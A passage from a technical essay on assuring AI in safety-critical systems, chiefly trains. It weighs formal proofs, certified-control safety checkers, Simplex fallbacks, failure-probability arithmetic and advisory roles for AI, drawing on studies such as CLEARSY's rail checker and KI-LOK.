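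- The makers may have overlooked a hazard. A passenger whose coat is caught in a door stands beside the train and not in front of it. The track ahead is clear, B is large, and the train departs in full agreement with the theorem. People who know railways think of this hazard; a verifier has no reason to look for it.
- The specification may be wrong. If it defines an obstacle as anything taller than half a metre, the program may ignore a child lying between the rails.
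- The world may not match the model. The earlier braking distance of 450 metres from 30 metres per second assumed a deceleration b of 1 metre per second squared. If wet leaves reduce b to 0.7, the train is still moving at about 16 metres per second, nearly 60 kilometres per hour, when it reaches the obstacle. The model also assumes that obstacles don't suddenly appear. If someone steps onto the track 200 metres ahead, B drops at once to −250, and no controller can correct that.
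- A sensor or another piece of hardware may be inaccurate or broken. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 20 metres, the train hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. If the network misses the crouching track worker, the program has no distance to work with.
- The train may not be running the program that the maker proved safe. A workshop may install last year's weights, or an engineer may round the weights to make the network faster and forget that the proof concerned the unrounded ones.
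- People may not behave as the maker assumed. The operator may leave the lens dirty, or staff may switch the detector off after a week of false alarms. Track workers who have learned that the train always stops may step aside later than they used to.

Engineers can bring some of these into the theorem. They can prove the result for every b of at least 0.7 and every distance error up to 20 metres, although this requires earlier braking. The theorem then assumes that b never falls below 0.7 and that the error never exceeds 20 metres. Even this stronger theorem therefore depends on measurements of brakes and sensors in bad weather, which have limited samples and a margin for error.

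Sirman and colleagues' proof about antibiotic doses has the same limit, but it is less obvious. In their theorem, the rate at which the patient's body removes the drug is a fixed number that someone supplies in advance. This rate depends on the kidneys, which the drug can damage. If that happens during treatment, the next dose produces a higher peak drug level than the theorem allows for. A hospital would want to know how often staff check the patient's kidney function, but the theorem does not cover this.

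Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would help with one item on the list. If a train's computer refuses to run any program without a valid proof, a workshop can't install the wrong version by mistake. Ammann treats a related problem as unsolved. A regulator who receives a proof from a manufacturer needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

### A dispute that began in 1979

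In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that proofs about programs would ever earn the trust that mathematicians place in theorems. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work. Published proofs often contain mistakes, and this process finds them. A proof about a program is long and dull, so hardly anyone would read it.

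Proof checkers have solved much of this problem. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do), has about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Few people would read such a proof out of interest, but a computer checks all of it. The computer can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. That still requires the social process, which Ammann expects to matter more as proofs grow, because trust then depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

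The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that one can prove by logic how a program behaves on an abstract machine, but only experience can show whether a physical computer follows that machine's rules. A proof can therefore never guarantee what a physical computer will do. Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that he had misrepresented their field, since nobody who verified programs believed that a proof could guarantee this.

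Both sides were angry, but they agreed on a good deal. If practitioners accept that a proof is about a model, they accept the part of Fetzer's argument that matters to an assessor. He left open how much this matters in practice. Computers follow their rules very reliably, and a guarantee that depends only on the processor multiplying correctly is very valuable.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems that coordinate data across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. For example, a server that crashed while saving its state could lose data. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. None were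 in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

These results support both sides. The proofs held for the part that is usually hardest to get right. But a lost file harms users whether or not the protocol was correct, and the developers would have found most of the bugs by testing the places where the proofs relied on assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to do this, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

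In a similar case from 2026, an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in Lean and proved the new version correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing the new version, which means feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs, revealed a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run, which the theorem didn't cover.

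The developers of seL4 have been unusually careful to publish their assumptions. Their proof connects an abstract specification to the C code, and the project's collection of proofs also contains parts about the compiled program, as *PROMISE* (2026) describes. The developers assume that the roughly 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code, and the cache handling are correct, that the processor works as documented, and that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The assumption about the processor is a serious one, because a proof about C code can't exclude hardware flaws such as Meltdown. That flaw, which researchers disclosed in 2018, let programs on many processors read memory they should not have been able to reach.

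The seL4 kernel is probably the strongest example in favour of formal proof. Ammann reports that in an American military research programme, components such as seL4 withstood long attacks by specialists on real systems, including a helicopter. The proof that the kernel keeps programs apart gave good reason to expect this result, but the military still had the attacks carried out, which provided evidence about the whole machine.

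### Where proofs have replaced tests

One of the earliest large uses of formal proof was on Paris Métro line 14, which opened with driverless trains in 1998. The manufacturer, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers write an abstract specification in logic and set theory, then add detail in steps until a program can translate the result into ordinary code. Each step generates statements that must be proved to show that the new version still does what the previous one required. Patrick Behm and colleagues reported in *Météor* (1999) that the project had produced about 86,000 lines of Ada code and nearly 28,000 such statements, most of which a computer proved automatically.

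Matra dropped unit tests for this software. A unit test checks a small piece of code against its detailed specification, and the proofs had already established that the code met that specification. Matra and the operator still reviewed the requirements, tested complete functions, tested the parts together and ran trains on the line. They also needed protection against hardware faults, so the safety computer added a check code to every value and updated it with every calculation. A fault would produce a mismatch and bring the train to a safe state. Behm and colleagues stated that the later tests had found no errors in the proved software.

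The line's passengers also wait behind platform doors that open only when a train has stopped, so the proved software never had to recognise a person. It worked with positions, speeds and door states, all of which an engineer can define.

DO-333, published in 2011 as a supplement to the aircraft software standard DO-178C, allows developers to meet some verification objectives with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. Airbus had already used proofs instead of unit tests for some of the A380's software.

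A developer who drops unit tests under DO-333 also can no longer measure how much of the code the tests exercise, and must provide other evidence instead. This includes showing that each requirement has been proved in full, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or superfluous code. The developer must also justify the method and every assumption in the analysis. If the proof concerns the source code, the developer must show that it also holds for the compiled program. Tests on the actual aircraft computer are still necessary.

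In both industries, proofs replaced the evidence that small pieces of code match their detailed specifications. This can save a great deal of work, but a trained detector has hardly any evidence of this kind to replace, because nobody writes detailed specifications for individual weights. The B method succeeded on line 14 because people had written down the intended behaviour before they produced the code, whereas an engineer who starts with a trained network and then looks for properties to prove works in the reverse order.

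### Objections to guarantees for AI

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticizes the newer proposals on the grounds that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not the world. A strong guarantee about the physical world, he argues, would require both an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. For the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, he considers biology too complex to provide either. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. Dickson replies that nobody can compute from a DNA sequence what it would do in a human population. He also doubts that buyers could rely on a proof supplied with a physical device, since they would have to inspect the device to know that the proof still applied.

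*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggests that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This is a weak objection for a train, because no likely revision will change braking distances. Worn brakes and wet leaves are much more pressing concerns because they can make those distances longer.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model only has to be detailed enough for the specification in question. Where knowledge is poor, the model can include explicit uncertainty or use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, as when a railway engineer assumes that the rails are wet every day of the year. They also propose monitoring the world model during operation and switching to a simpler backup system if observations contradict its predictions.

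The first part of this answer works well for braking but less well for a camera, where a pessimistic model would have to allow for almost any image and the train would hardly ever move. The second part depends on the system detecting that something is wrong. *Science of Safe AI* points out that monitoring during operation lacks ground truth, the correct answers to compare with. If the crouching worker looks like an ordinary cabinet in the camera image, no observation contradicts the model.

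Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a learned world model is safe. Errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates itself. A proof based on a learned world model would inherit these errors, and the maker would have to make much the same case for the world model as for the detector.

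*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing work can't achieve provable guarantees for such systems, because specifications are missing and modern networks are too large to analyse. It also argues that a faultless network probably doesn't exist for any real task, since failures are so easy to find.

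They support this by dividing a network's error rate into three parts:

total error = training shortfall + design shortfall + ambiguity

The first part is the distance between this network and the best one with the same structure. The second is the distance between that network and the best possible classifier. More training or a better structure could in theory reduce both to zero. The third comes from cases with no single right answer. If one person labels a grey shape 400 metres away as a track worker and another labels it as a post, no classifier can match both labels, and a proof can't show which is correct.

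Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose *provable statistical guarantees*. Engineers would first use tests and analysis to find and repair weaknesses, then establish an upper limit on the network's probability of failure and use it to derive a limit for the whole system. This is more realistic, but the word "provable" can mislead because the limit still depends on a sample that represents real operation. For a high SIL, establishing the limit would again require the long tests that a formal proof was meant to avoid.

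Tegmark and Omohundro can reply that they never expected to install the network. Ammann concedes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and suggests training a second AI to find a certificate, such as a barrier function, that a small trusted program can check. Both replies are reasonable for control, where the quantities are measured numbers, but neither provides a definition of a person in an image.

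### Cheaper proofs and the same specification

Until recently, developers usually didn't prove software correct because the labour was too expensive. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for roughly every 435 lines of C. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still describes verified code as too expensive for most production use. AI is quickly lowering the cost, and formal proof suits AI unusually well because a checker rejects every wrong attempt.

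Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on seL4's proofs and tested it on 660 theorems that they had kept out of the training. People had already written the theorems, the definitions and the supporting results. The model proved 51.67% of the theorems, compared with an earlier best of 27.06% on a different selection. It has seven billion parameters and runs on a company's own computers. Larger models may well do better, but size alone isn't enough. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem that experts prove in three steps. Two general reasoning models identified its source but couldn't prove it, even after several rounds of error messages.

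In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, collected 12,504 formal specifications for new programs and asked general language models to write both the program and the proof.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The figures date from September 2025 and are probably out of date. On the related task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

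By 2026, AI was producing larger pieces of verified software. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software that runs without an operating system, including encryption and the protocol that protects web connections. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* covers the translation of 1,276 statements from a textbook on program proofs into Lean. The company says this took about two person-days of human effort and estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. The company is assessing its own work, but even a tenth of the claimed 350-fold saving would be very large. But in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, and says that AI cannot yet prove it correct.

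In the translation project, one specification covered every statement, because a translation is correct if it preserves the meaning. Philipp's protocols have published standards that describe what the software must do. The project teams could concentrate on the proofs because the specification was either mostly written already or easy to write.

Zlib shows how much can depend on the specification even in a simple case. Leaving aside a condition on size, the theorem is:

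decompress(compress(data)) = data, for all data

It is important that decompressing a file restores the original, but a program that returns every file unchanged, without compressing anything, also satisfies the theorem. The theorem also doesn't establish whether other programs can read the compressed files. The AI's version also passed zlib's ordinary test suite, which provides evidence on such points.

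AI can also help to write specifications. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents studied three existing programs, wrote specifications and proved theorems about them, with almost no human involvement. They produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Such agents can be very useful to an engineer who forgot to consider, for example, whether a value should ever be negative. But agents that derive a specification from a program may copy its mistakes, and when the two conflict, someone has to decide which one is wrong. The answer may be obvious for a drone's altitude, but how close a train may pass to a track worker depends on what the railway and the public will tolerate.

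Easier proofs should nevertheless change what assessors ask for. If proving a braking calculation correct takes an afternoon, a maker who offers only unit tests will need to justify that choice. The same applies to the program that supervises the train's speed and to any program that checks the network's answers against simple physical limits. These programs work with distances, speeds and times, and engineers can write down what the programs must do. The trained detector benefits much less, because its maker still has no complete statement to prove. Makers who want to benefit from easier proofs therefore have a reason to assign as much of the safety function as possible to components that people can specify.

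## Checking AI outputs with a conventional safety controller

One way to keep a trained network out of the safety proof is to give it no direct control over the train. The network outputs an answer, such as "the track is clear for 600 metres", and a small conventional program, the safety controller, checks it. The train may act on the answer only if the check succeeds. If the check fails or no answer arrives in time, the controller applies the brakes.

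The controller must meet the SIL required for the whole function because it is the last component that can prevent the accident. If it catches the network's dangerous mistakes, the network itself needs no SIL, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof of safety.

Braband and Schäbe would assign AI a share of the permitted failures, but they also see a second option, which is to check the AI's outputs with a conventional safety controller. According to Shubinsky and colleagues, they assume that this controller is an additional device whose structure stays constant, so engineers can prove its safety by conventional methods.

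### Checking the output or watching the plant

A safety controller can check the AI's commands or monitor the state of the equipment. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, point out that the choice affects how much freedom the AI has. Suppose a network chooses the speed of a train. A controller that checks outputs examines every command to accelerate before it takes effect and blocks any that breaks its rules, even one cleverer than anything a conventional program would have chosen. A controller that monitors the state of the train measures its speed and position, and intervenes only when the train gets close to danger.

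Winther and Fredriksen use the term *safety bag* for an architecture that prevents a failure of the AI from putting the system into a hazardous state. They describe how to add AI to an existing plant in this way. If the plant already has an independent safety function, like the trip system of a nuclear reactor, the new monitor only has to switch back to the old control program when the AI performs badly. This avoids needless shutdowns, and the maker has to show only that the additions don't interfere with the safety function. If there is no such function, the maker has to support three claims:

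- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old control program can keep the plant safe from that point on.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old program from doing so.

The first two depend on how quickly the plant changes. A tank that takes ten minutes to overflow leaves plenty of time to switch, while a car that swerves towards a wall leaves almost none.

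The Simplex architecture is a general version of this arrangement. It runs a high-performance controller alongside one that engineers have kept simple and developed with great care. The designers define a set of safe states and, within it, a smaller *recovery region* from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. When the system reaches the edge of the recovery region, the simple controller takes over.

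On the train, this happens when the barrier function B has fallen almost to zero, meaning the obstacle is barely further away than the braking distance. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a secondary controller that uses the control laws of the older 747 keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

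A controller can also correct a command instead of taking over. For automated laboratories, *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes calculating the smallest change to the AI's command that keeps temperatures, pressures and robot movements within their limits. If the command is already safe, it stays as it is.

All these controllers need to know the true state of the equipment. In a Simplex system, the simple controller receives the distance to a person on the track from an external source, so if the neural network that interprets the images misses the person, both controllers use the same wrong distance.

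### Making the AI supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues first considered giving the controller its own, simpler perception. They concluded that such a controller can't be verifiable, tolerant (it doesn't intervene unnecessarily) and sensitive (it prevents accidents across a wide range of conditions) at the same time.

Snow is difficult for a simple safety controller to handle. A lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, also receives reflections from snowflakes. If the controller brakes for every close reflection, the car stops whenever it snows. If it brakes only when at least a tenth of the reflections are close, it can miss a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the view. A good snow filter would solve this, but it would make the controller too complicated to verify.

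In their alternative, certified control, the main system filters the snow and then has to justify its decision. It sends the controller a *certificate*, which contains the proposed action and the sensor readings that show it to be safe. The main system may select readings but can't invent them, because the sensor adds a digital signature to each one. To approve driving on, the controller checks that:

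- every laser point in the certificate is at least a stopping distance away
- the points extend across the whole lane, from side to side and from bottom to top
- the gaps between neighbouring points don't exceed a set limit.

Each point shows that the beam travelled to it without hitting anything. An obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one beam, so no such obstacle can be there. If the snow filter misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and deletes its points, the pattern has a hole. The controller then rejects the certificate, which causes a stop instead of a collision.

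This approach works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The controller has 32 lines of code. The main system has 2,162, including its software libraries, even though it uses no machine learning. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the 32 lines meet the specification. They used the solver Z3 to check the key step of the geometric argument for rows of up to about 100 points.

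The researchers also tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car. With confetti as snow, the controller accepted certificates for a clear lane. It rejected the certificates when the researchers made the filter delete plastic cables that represented branches. The experiments did not yet include the digital signatures, but in a separate test, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds.

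The guarantee covers only the size of objects. The controller cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same dimensions, and a tall, thin pole can fit into a gap between beams. Distance is a further problem for railways, because neighbouring beams must be no more than about 0.025 degrees apart to keep the gaps to 20 centimetres at a braking distance of 450 metres.

Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate, for camera-based lane detection, but have not formally verified it. The main system proposes two lane lines. The controller tests whether they are parallel and the right distance apart, 12 feet on an American freeway, and uses simple image processing to confirm there are markings where the lines should be. On recorded drives, this caught several mistakes by openpilot, an existing driving system. Railway engineers have since applied the same idea to rails.

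### Two rails 1,435 millimetres apart

The French company CLEARSY carried out the study for the International Union of Railways (UIC). Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presented it at a UIC congress in Beijing. The task is to determine how far the track ahead of a train is free:

1. A camera at the front of the train sends its image to a neural network of a type called U-Net, which marks regions in images. The network proposes the path of the track.
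2. The safety controller receives the proposed path and the image from a second camera. It looks for the edges of the rails, but only along the lines that the network has marked, so it doesn't have to find the track itself.
3. It calculates from the geometry of the camera whether the two lines could be rails. They must be 1,435 millimetres apart and parallel, even in a curve, and must not bend or climb more sharply than a railway can.
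4. If all checks succeed, it calculates the distance to the end of the confirmed path and passes it to the train's control system. Otherwise it reports a free distance of zero.

The second camera also guards against a faulty first one. If one camera has slipped out of position, the path from the first image won't match the rails in the second.

CLEARSY trained the network from scratch on 650 images from the computer game Microsoft Train Simulator. The network was about 90% accurate, which Henon thinks could be improved because the training set was small and unbalanced. He considers the proof of concept successful and says the method could make it possible to reach the highest safety levels. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) also states that safety relies solely on the controller. But the presentation does not report how often the controller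 accepted wrong paths or rejected good ones.

The safety argument starts from the property that the distance the controller reports must always be shorter than the distance that is actually free. Henon divides this into four claims: a path that passes the checks is free track, the formulas for the distance are correct, the program implements them correctly, and the computer runs the program reliably. Engineers then break these claims down until each one follows from the design or becomes a condition of use.

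*Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025), a short paper on continuing work, describes a controller developed with the B method, which engineers had used for the Paris Métro's driverless trains. The controller runs on a safety-grade computing platform. This approach strongly supports the claim that the program is correct, but Lecomte says the work doesn't address the full certification process.

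The B method can't establish that a path with visible rails is free. Henon supports this claim with the argument that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of the train. That works for a car or a fallen tree lying across both rails. A person standing between the rails is a harder case. Suppose the person is half a metre wide and stands 100 metres ahead, and the camera looks straight along the track. Because the rails appear to converge with distance, the person's body hides them only beyond about 287 metres:

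100 m × 1.435 / 0.5 = 287 m

If the network misses the person and proposes a path that continues past them, a check of the rails alone could confirm up to 287 metres of free track. A train that needs 250 metres to stop would keep going. The neighbouring track also has two parallel rails the right distance apart, and Henon acknowledges that the argument needs further details where there are several tracks.

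CLEARSY built the system only to test the method, and a real product would combine several kinds of sensors. A lidar check like the one for the model car might close the gap between the rails. If the controller instead had to recognise people in the image, it would need the kind of perception that the design is meant to avoid.

### A checker that made the train less safe

The German research project KI-LOK measured how a network and a checker perform together. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a train that has to cross a shunting yard and obey the signals. At each step, the simulation picked a suitable image from real videos of the track, and a network of the widely used YOLO type searched it for signals.

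They tested two safeguards. The checker cuts the supposed signal out of the image and searches it for the expected shapes with conventional image processing. If it can't find them, it rejects the detection. The other safeguard, a "safety shield", uses a map of the yard. It ignores signals in places where the map shows none, and stops the train if the network finds no signal where there should be one. Each combination ran 500 times:

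| | Average distance | Runs without a dangerous situation | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.4 | 100% | 500 | none |
| Checker only | 221.2 | 63.2% | 0 | 2,335 |
| Shield only | 247.8 | 82.8% | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Both | 216.8 | 63.0% | 0 | 2,094 |

Without safeguards, the train stopped almost at once in every run for a stop signal that didn't exist, so it was safe but useless. The checker removed every false detection, but when Gruteser and colleagues added it to the shield, the number of correct detections fell by 77%. The runs also became somewhat shorter, which explains part of the fall, but false rejections must account for most of it.

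Adding the checker also made the shielded train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to cases where a signal changes from proceed to stop. The network first correctly detects the proceed signal, which satisfies the shield. It then detects the stop signal too, but the checker wrongly rejects that detection, and the train runs past the signal. Letting stop signals bypass the checker raised the share of safe runs to 80.4%, about the same as with the shield alone.

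These rates are weak evidence about a railway in service, because the network was poor and the image collection was small, but the cause of the failure matters more. In the CLEARSY study, the train needs the network's output to proceed, so it stops if the checker rejects that output. Here the network had to detect a reason to stop, and a rejection removed that reason. A checker also can't examine a detection that the network never made. Designers therefore have to arrange the task so that the train stands still unless someone or something has shown that it may move.

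### Illustration: errors with a shared cause

Suppose the network fails to notice one obstacle in 1,000 and reports a clear track, and the controller accepts one such false report in 100,000. If the two fail independently, the probabilities multiply:

1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/100,000,000

Now suppose that 1% of the network's errors have a cause that also blinds the controller. A person between the rails could be such a case if the controller looks only at the rails. The controller then accepts all of these errors:

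1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The other 99% add only about one in 100 million, so the overall figure is roughly one in 100,000, a thousand times worse than if the failures were independent. A better controller helps only if it removes the shared cause.

On the scale for functions that respond to single demands, a failure probability of one in 100,000 still meets SIL 4, so the arrangement can tolerate some shared causes. But engineers need to know what share of the network's errors the controller also misses. If it were 10% instead of 1%, the failure probability would be one in 10,000, which only meets SIL 3. To show with 95% confidence that the share is at most 1%, the 3/n rule requires 300 independent network errors, all caught by the controller. If the network makes one error per 1,000 obstacles, the test needs about 300,000 obstacles.

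In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call it simplistic to multiply two systems' failure probabilities of one in 10,000 and claim a combined probability of one in 100 million. They see no feasible way to confirm that the systems fail independently, and no strong reason to believe that they do, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Engineers can still gain modest confidence in independence and look for evidence against it.

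### Illustration: false rejections

A controller can also be too strict. Suppose the network makes ten proposals a second, all of them good, and the controller wrongly rejects one in 1,000:

10 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 36 false rejections an hour

If the AI makes 10 proposals per second and the safety controller rejects one good proposal in 1,000, it rejects a good proposal every 100 seconds on average. If each of these rejections stops the train, the controller could reject at most one good proposal in 36 million to limit false stops to one in 1,000 hours.

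The controller could instead wait for three rejections in a row before stopping the train. At 30 metres per second, the train would travel six metres further while the controller waited for the two extra images. False stops would occur only about once in 28,000 hours if rejections were independent, but they are not, because successive images are similar. If wet leaves cover the rails, the controller may reject every image until the train has passed them.

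A train may also have some distance in reserve. If the controller has just confirmed 600 metres and the train needs 450 to stop, it can travel another 150 metres, or five seconds, before it has to brake, but somebody could step onto the track in that time. Jackson and colleagues also suggest combining evidence from several images, but their controller checks each certificate separately.

Winther and Fredriksen describe unnecessary interventions as a reliability problem, which is easier to handle than a safety problem because it requires less rigorous proof. This is reasonable for a chemical plant that can shut down gently. But emergency braking can injure standing passengers, and Jackson and colleagues concede that false interventions are more troublesome when the intervention itself is risky.

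### The hybrid shunting locomotive

Shubinsky and colleagues claim that this kind of arrangement can raise a control system from SIL 2 to SIL 3. Their shunting locomotive combines an automatic signalling system in the cab, machine vision for detecting obstacles, and a simpler safety device. A driver takes control if the signalling system and the machine vision both fail.

The existing signalling system has a single processing channel, which limits it to SIL 2. The safety device monitors it by comparing the sequence of instructions that the computer executes with stored reference patterns. The locomotive also compares the signalling system's information with what the cameras see. If the signalling system expects a shunting signal at a certain place, for example, the cameras should find one there. Shubinsky and colleagues treat these comparisons as a virtual second channel, and rate the locomotive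 at SIL 3 as long as all three systems work. The average time until one of them fails is:

T = 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

The three values of λ are the failure rates of the safety device, the signalling system and the machine vision. Shubinsky and colleagues assume one failure in 100 million hours for the safety device. To take an invented figure for the other two, if each failed once in 10,000 hours, the locomotive would stay at SIL 3 for about 5,000 hours on average. In their own calculation, it stays at SIL 3 for more than a quarter of the average time to system failure. The average time before the locomotive has to stop for safety reasons can triple.

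These results come from a model that uses experts' estimates of failure rates and assumes that the locomotive detects almost every failure of the signalling system and the machine vision. That assumption is plausible for a broken camera or a computer that executes the wrong instruction. But if the network overlooks the crouching track worker, the checks may detect nothing, because the computer has executed every instruction correctly and the cameras may still detect every signal in its expected place. The claimed rise to SIL 3 therefore applies much better to equipment failures than to the network's recognition errors.

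As a partial solution, Shubinsky and colleagues suggest comparing the locomotive's view with that of fixed trackside cameras, which may show the worker from another side. This doesn't help where there are no such cameras. They also say that machine vision in an automatic train should itself meet SIL 4 requirements, which would again require the proof that a safety controller is supposed to make unnecessary.

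### When there is nothing simple to check

Some answers are as hard to check as to find. Jackson and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, meaning that the points of one can be matched with those of the other so that lines join the same pairs in both. A program that answers "yes" can supply the matching, which is easy to check. If it answers "no", it has no matching to supply, and a checker may have to try every possible one.

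The answer "There is no person in this image" is also hard for a conventional controller to check. A laser beam that reaches a distant point is direct evidence of empty space along its path, but a camera image offers no comparable evidence, so the controller would have to search for people itself. Checking is even harder with a network that turns images directly into brake commands, because it produces no intermediate result, such as a path, for the controller to examine.

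The arrangement also needs a safe state that the system can reach in time. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its backup must be able to fly and land it. On a motorway, sudden braking when the road ahead is clear can cause a collision.

A simple safety controller can still depend on a trained network for its information. Many proposed safeguards for self-driving cars check whether a planned manoeuvre keeps enough distance from other road users, but they take the positions of those road users from the car's own perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, a manoeuvre that would hit the pedestrian can still pass the check.

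### Trusting the architecture instead of the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems, make the general case for this approach. They conclude that the safety case should rely as little as possible on the trained parts and rest on the architecture around them, because testing alone can't show that failures are very rare, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough to supply the missing evidence. They regard the alternative that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, a mathematical guarantee for the AI system, as speculative.

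Of the eight architectures compared, only those with a final guard that uses no AI to perceive the world or to act make strong assurance possible. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area because it can measure the drone's position without interpreting images.

A guard that relies on the AI's perception of its surroundings is much weaker. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard with the same information would have been no better able to predict it.

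When a conventional guard is too crude, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers, as in nuclear power plants. In a car, the main AI system drives, a second AI system with different perception watches for danger, and a conventional guard brakes in an emergency. If the main system identifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and decides to drive over it, the guard, which can't identify the object, would brake hard at the last moment. The second system can't identify it either, but it sees the object earlier and changes lanes. The second system is meant to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, and the safety case doesn't depend on it.

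The main objection to a conventional safety controller is that it may protect against too few dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, while automatic braking mainly addresses collisions with something ahead. Robotaxis in San Francisco have also obstructed emergency crews without hitting anyone. The strongest reason to improve the AI itself is that more sophisticated perception could recognise many dangers earlier and allow a gentler response. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that cars and many other systems will need both approaches.

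They suggest reducing crude interventions by giving the vehicle several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, and a detector that chooses between them. The detector needs its own proof. This should be easier on a railway, because a train runs on a known line and its position can determine which guard to use. In a tunnel with a fixed profile, for instance, almost anything a distance sensor detects inside the profile is an obstacle.

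Designers can also change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus that doesn't need elaborate perception because it runs on its own closed track. The platform doors of Paris Métro line 14 likewise keep people off the track. A main line with level crossings and track workers is much harder to close off, and a conventional guard there would have to detect people on the track without a trained network.

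## Keeping AI in an assisting role

On most main lines, the driver already watches for people on the track. If the driver remains responsible for braking, AI can watch the track as well and only give warnings. When the AI misses a track worker, the driver is no worse off than on a train without AI, provided the driver still watches just as carefully. The AI's mistakes then can't cause an accident by themselves. Such a warning system needs no SIL, and its maker doesn't have to prove that the network recognises people correctly.

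Braband and Schäbe see only two ways to avoid an extensive safety assessment of the AI: using a conventional safety controller, or giving the AI a job in which its errors have no critical consequences. An assisting role can be such a job, but only if a person can always override the AI and a risk analysis confirms that no SIL is necessary.

### Why the risk analysis remains

A maker can't skip the risk analysis by calling the AI an assistant, because only the analysis shows whether the AI just assists. According to Braband and Schäbe, whether speech recognition needs a SIL depends on what happens with the result and whether there is a safe backup. A program that turns a driver's spoken remarks into a written log can make mistakes without hurting anyone. If the same program opens the doors when the driver says "open", one mistake at the wrong moment can kill a passenger. Analysts therefore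 have to trace what a person or machine would do with each possible wrong output.

They also have to examine the override. It helps little if the driver has no time to use it or can't tell that the AI is wrong, and it can also cause harm. In June 2026, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, left a residential street at more than 70 miles per hour and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that federal investigators concluded he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed. On a train, an override that can only apply the brakes is much easier to justify than one that can also release them.

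### From cab warnings to draft code

Railways have several uses for AI that advises. Braband and Schäbe list warning systems for drivers, energy-optimised routing and predictive maintenance.

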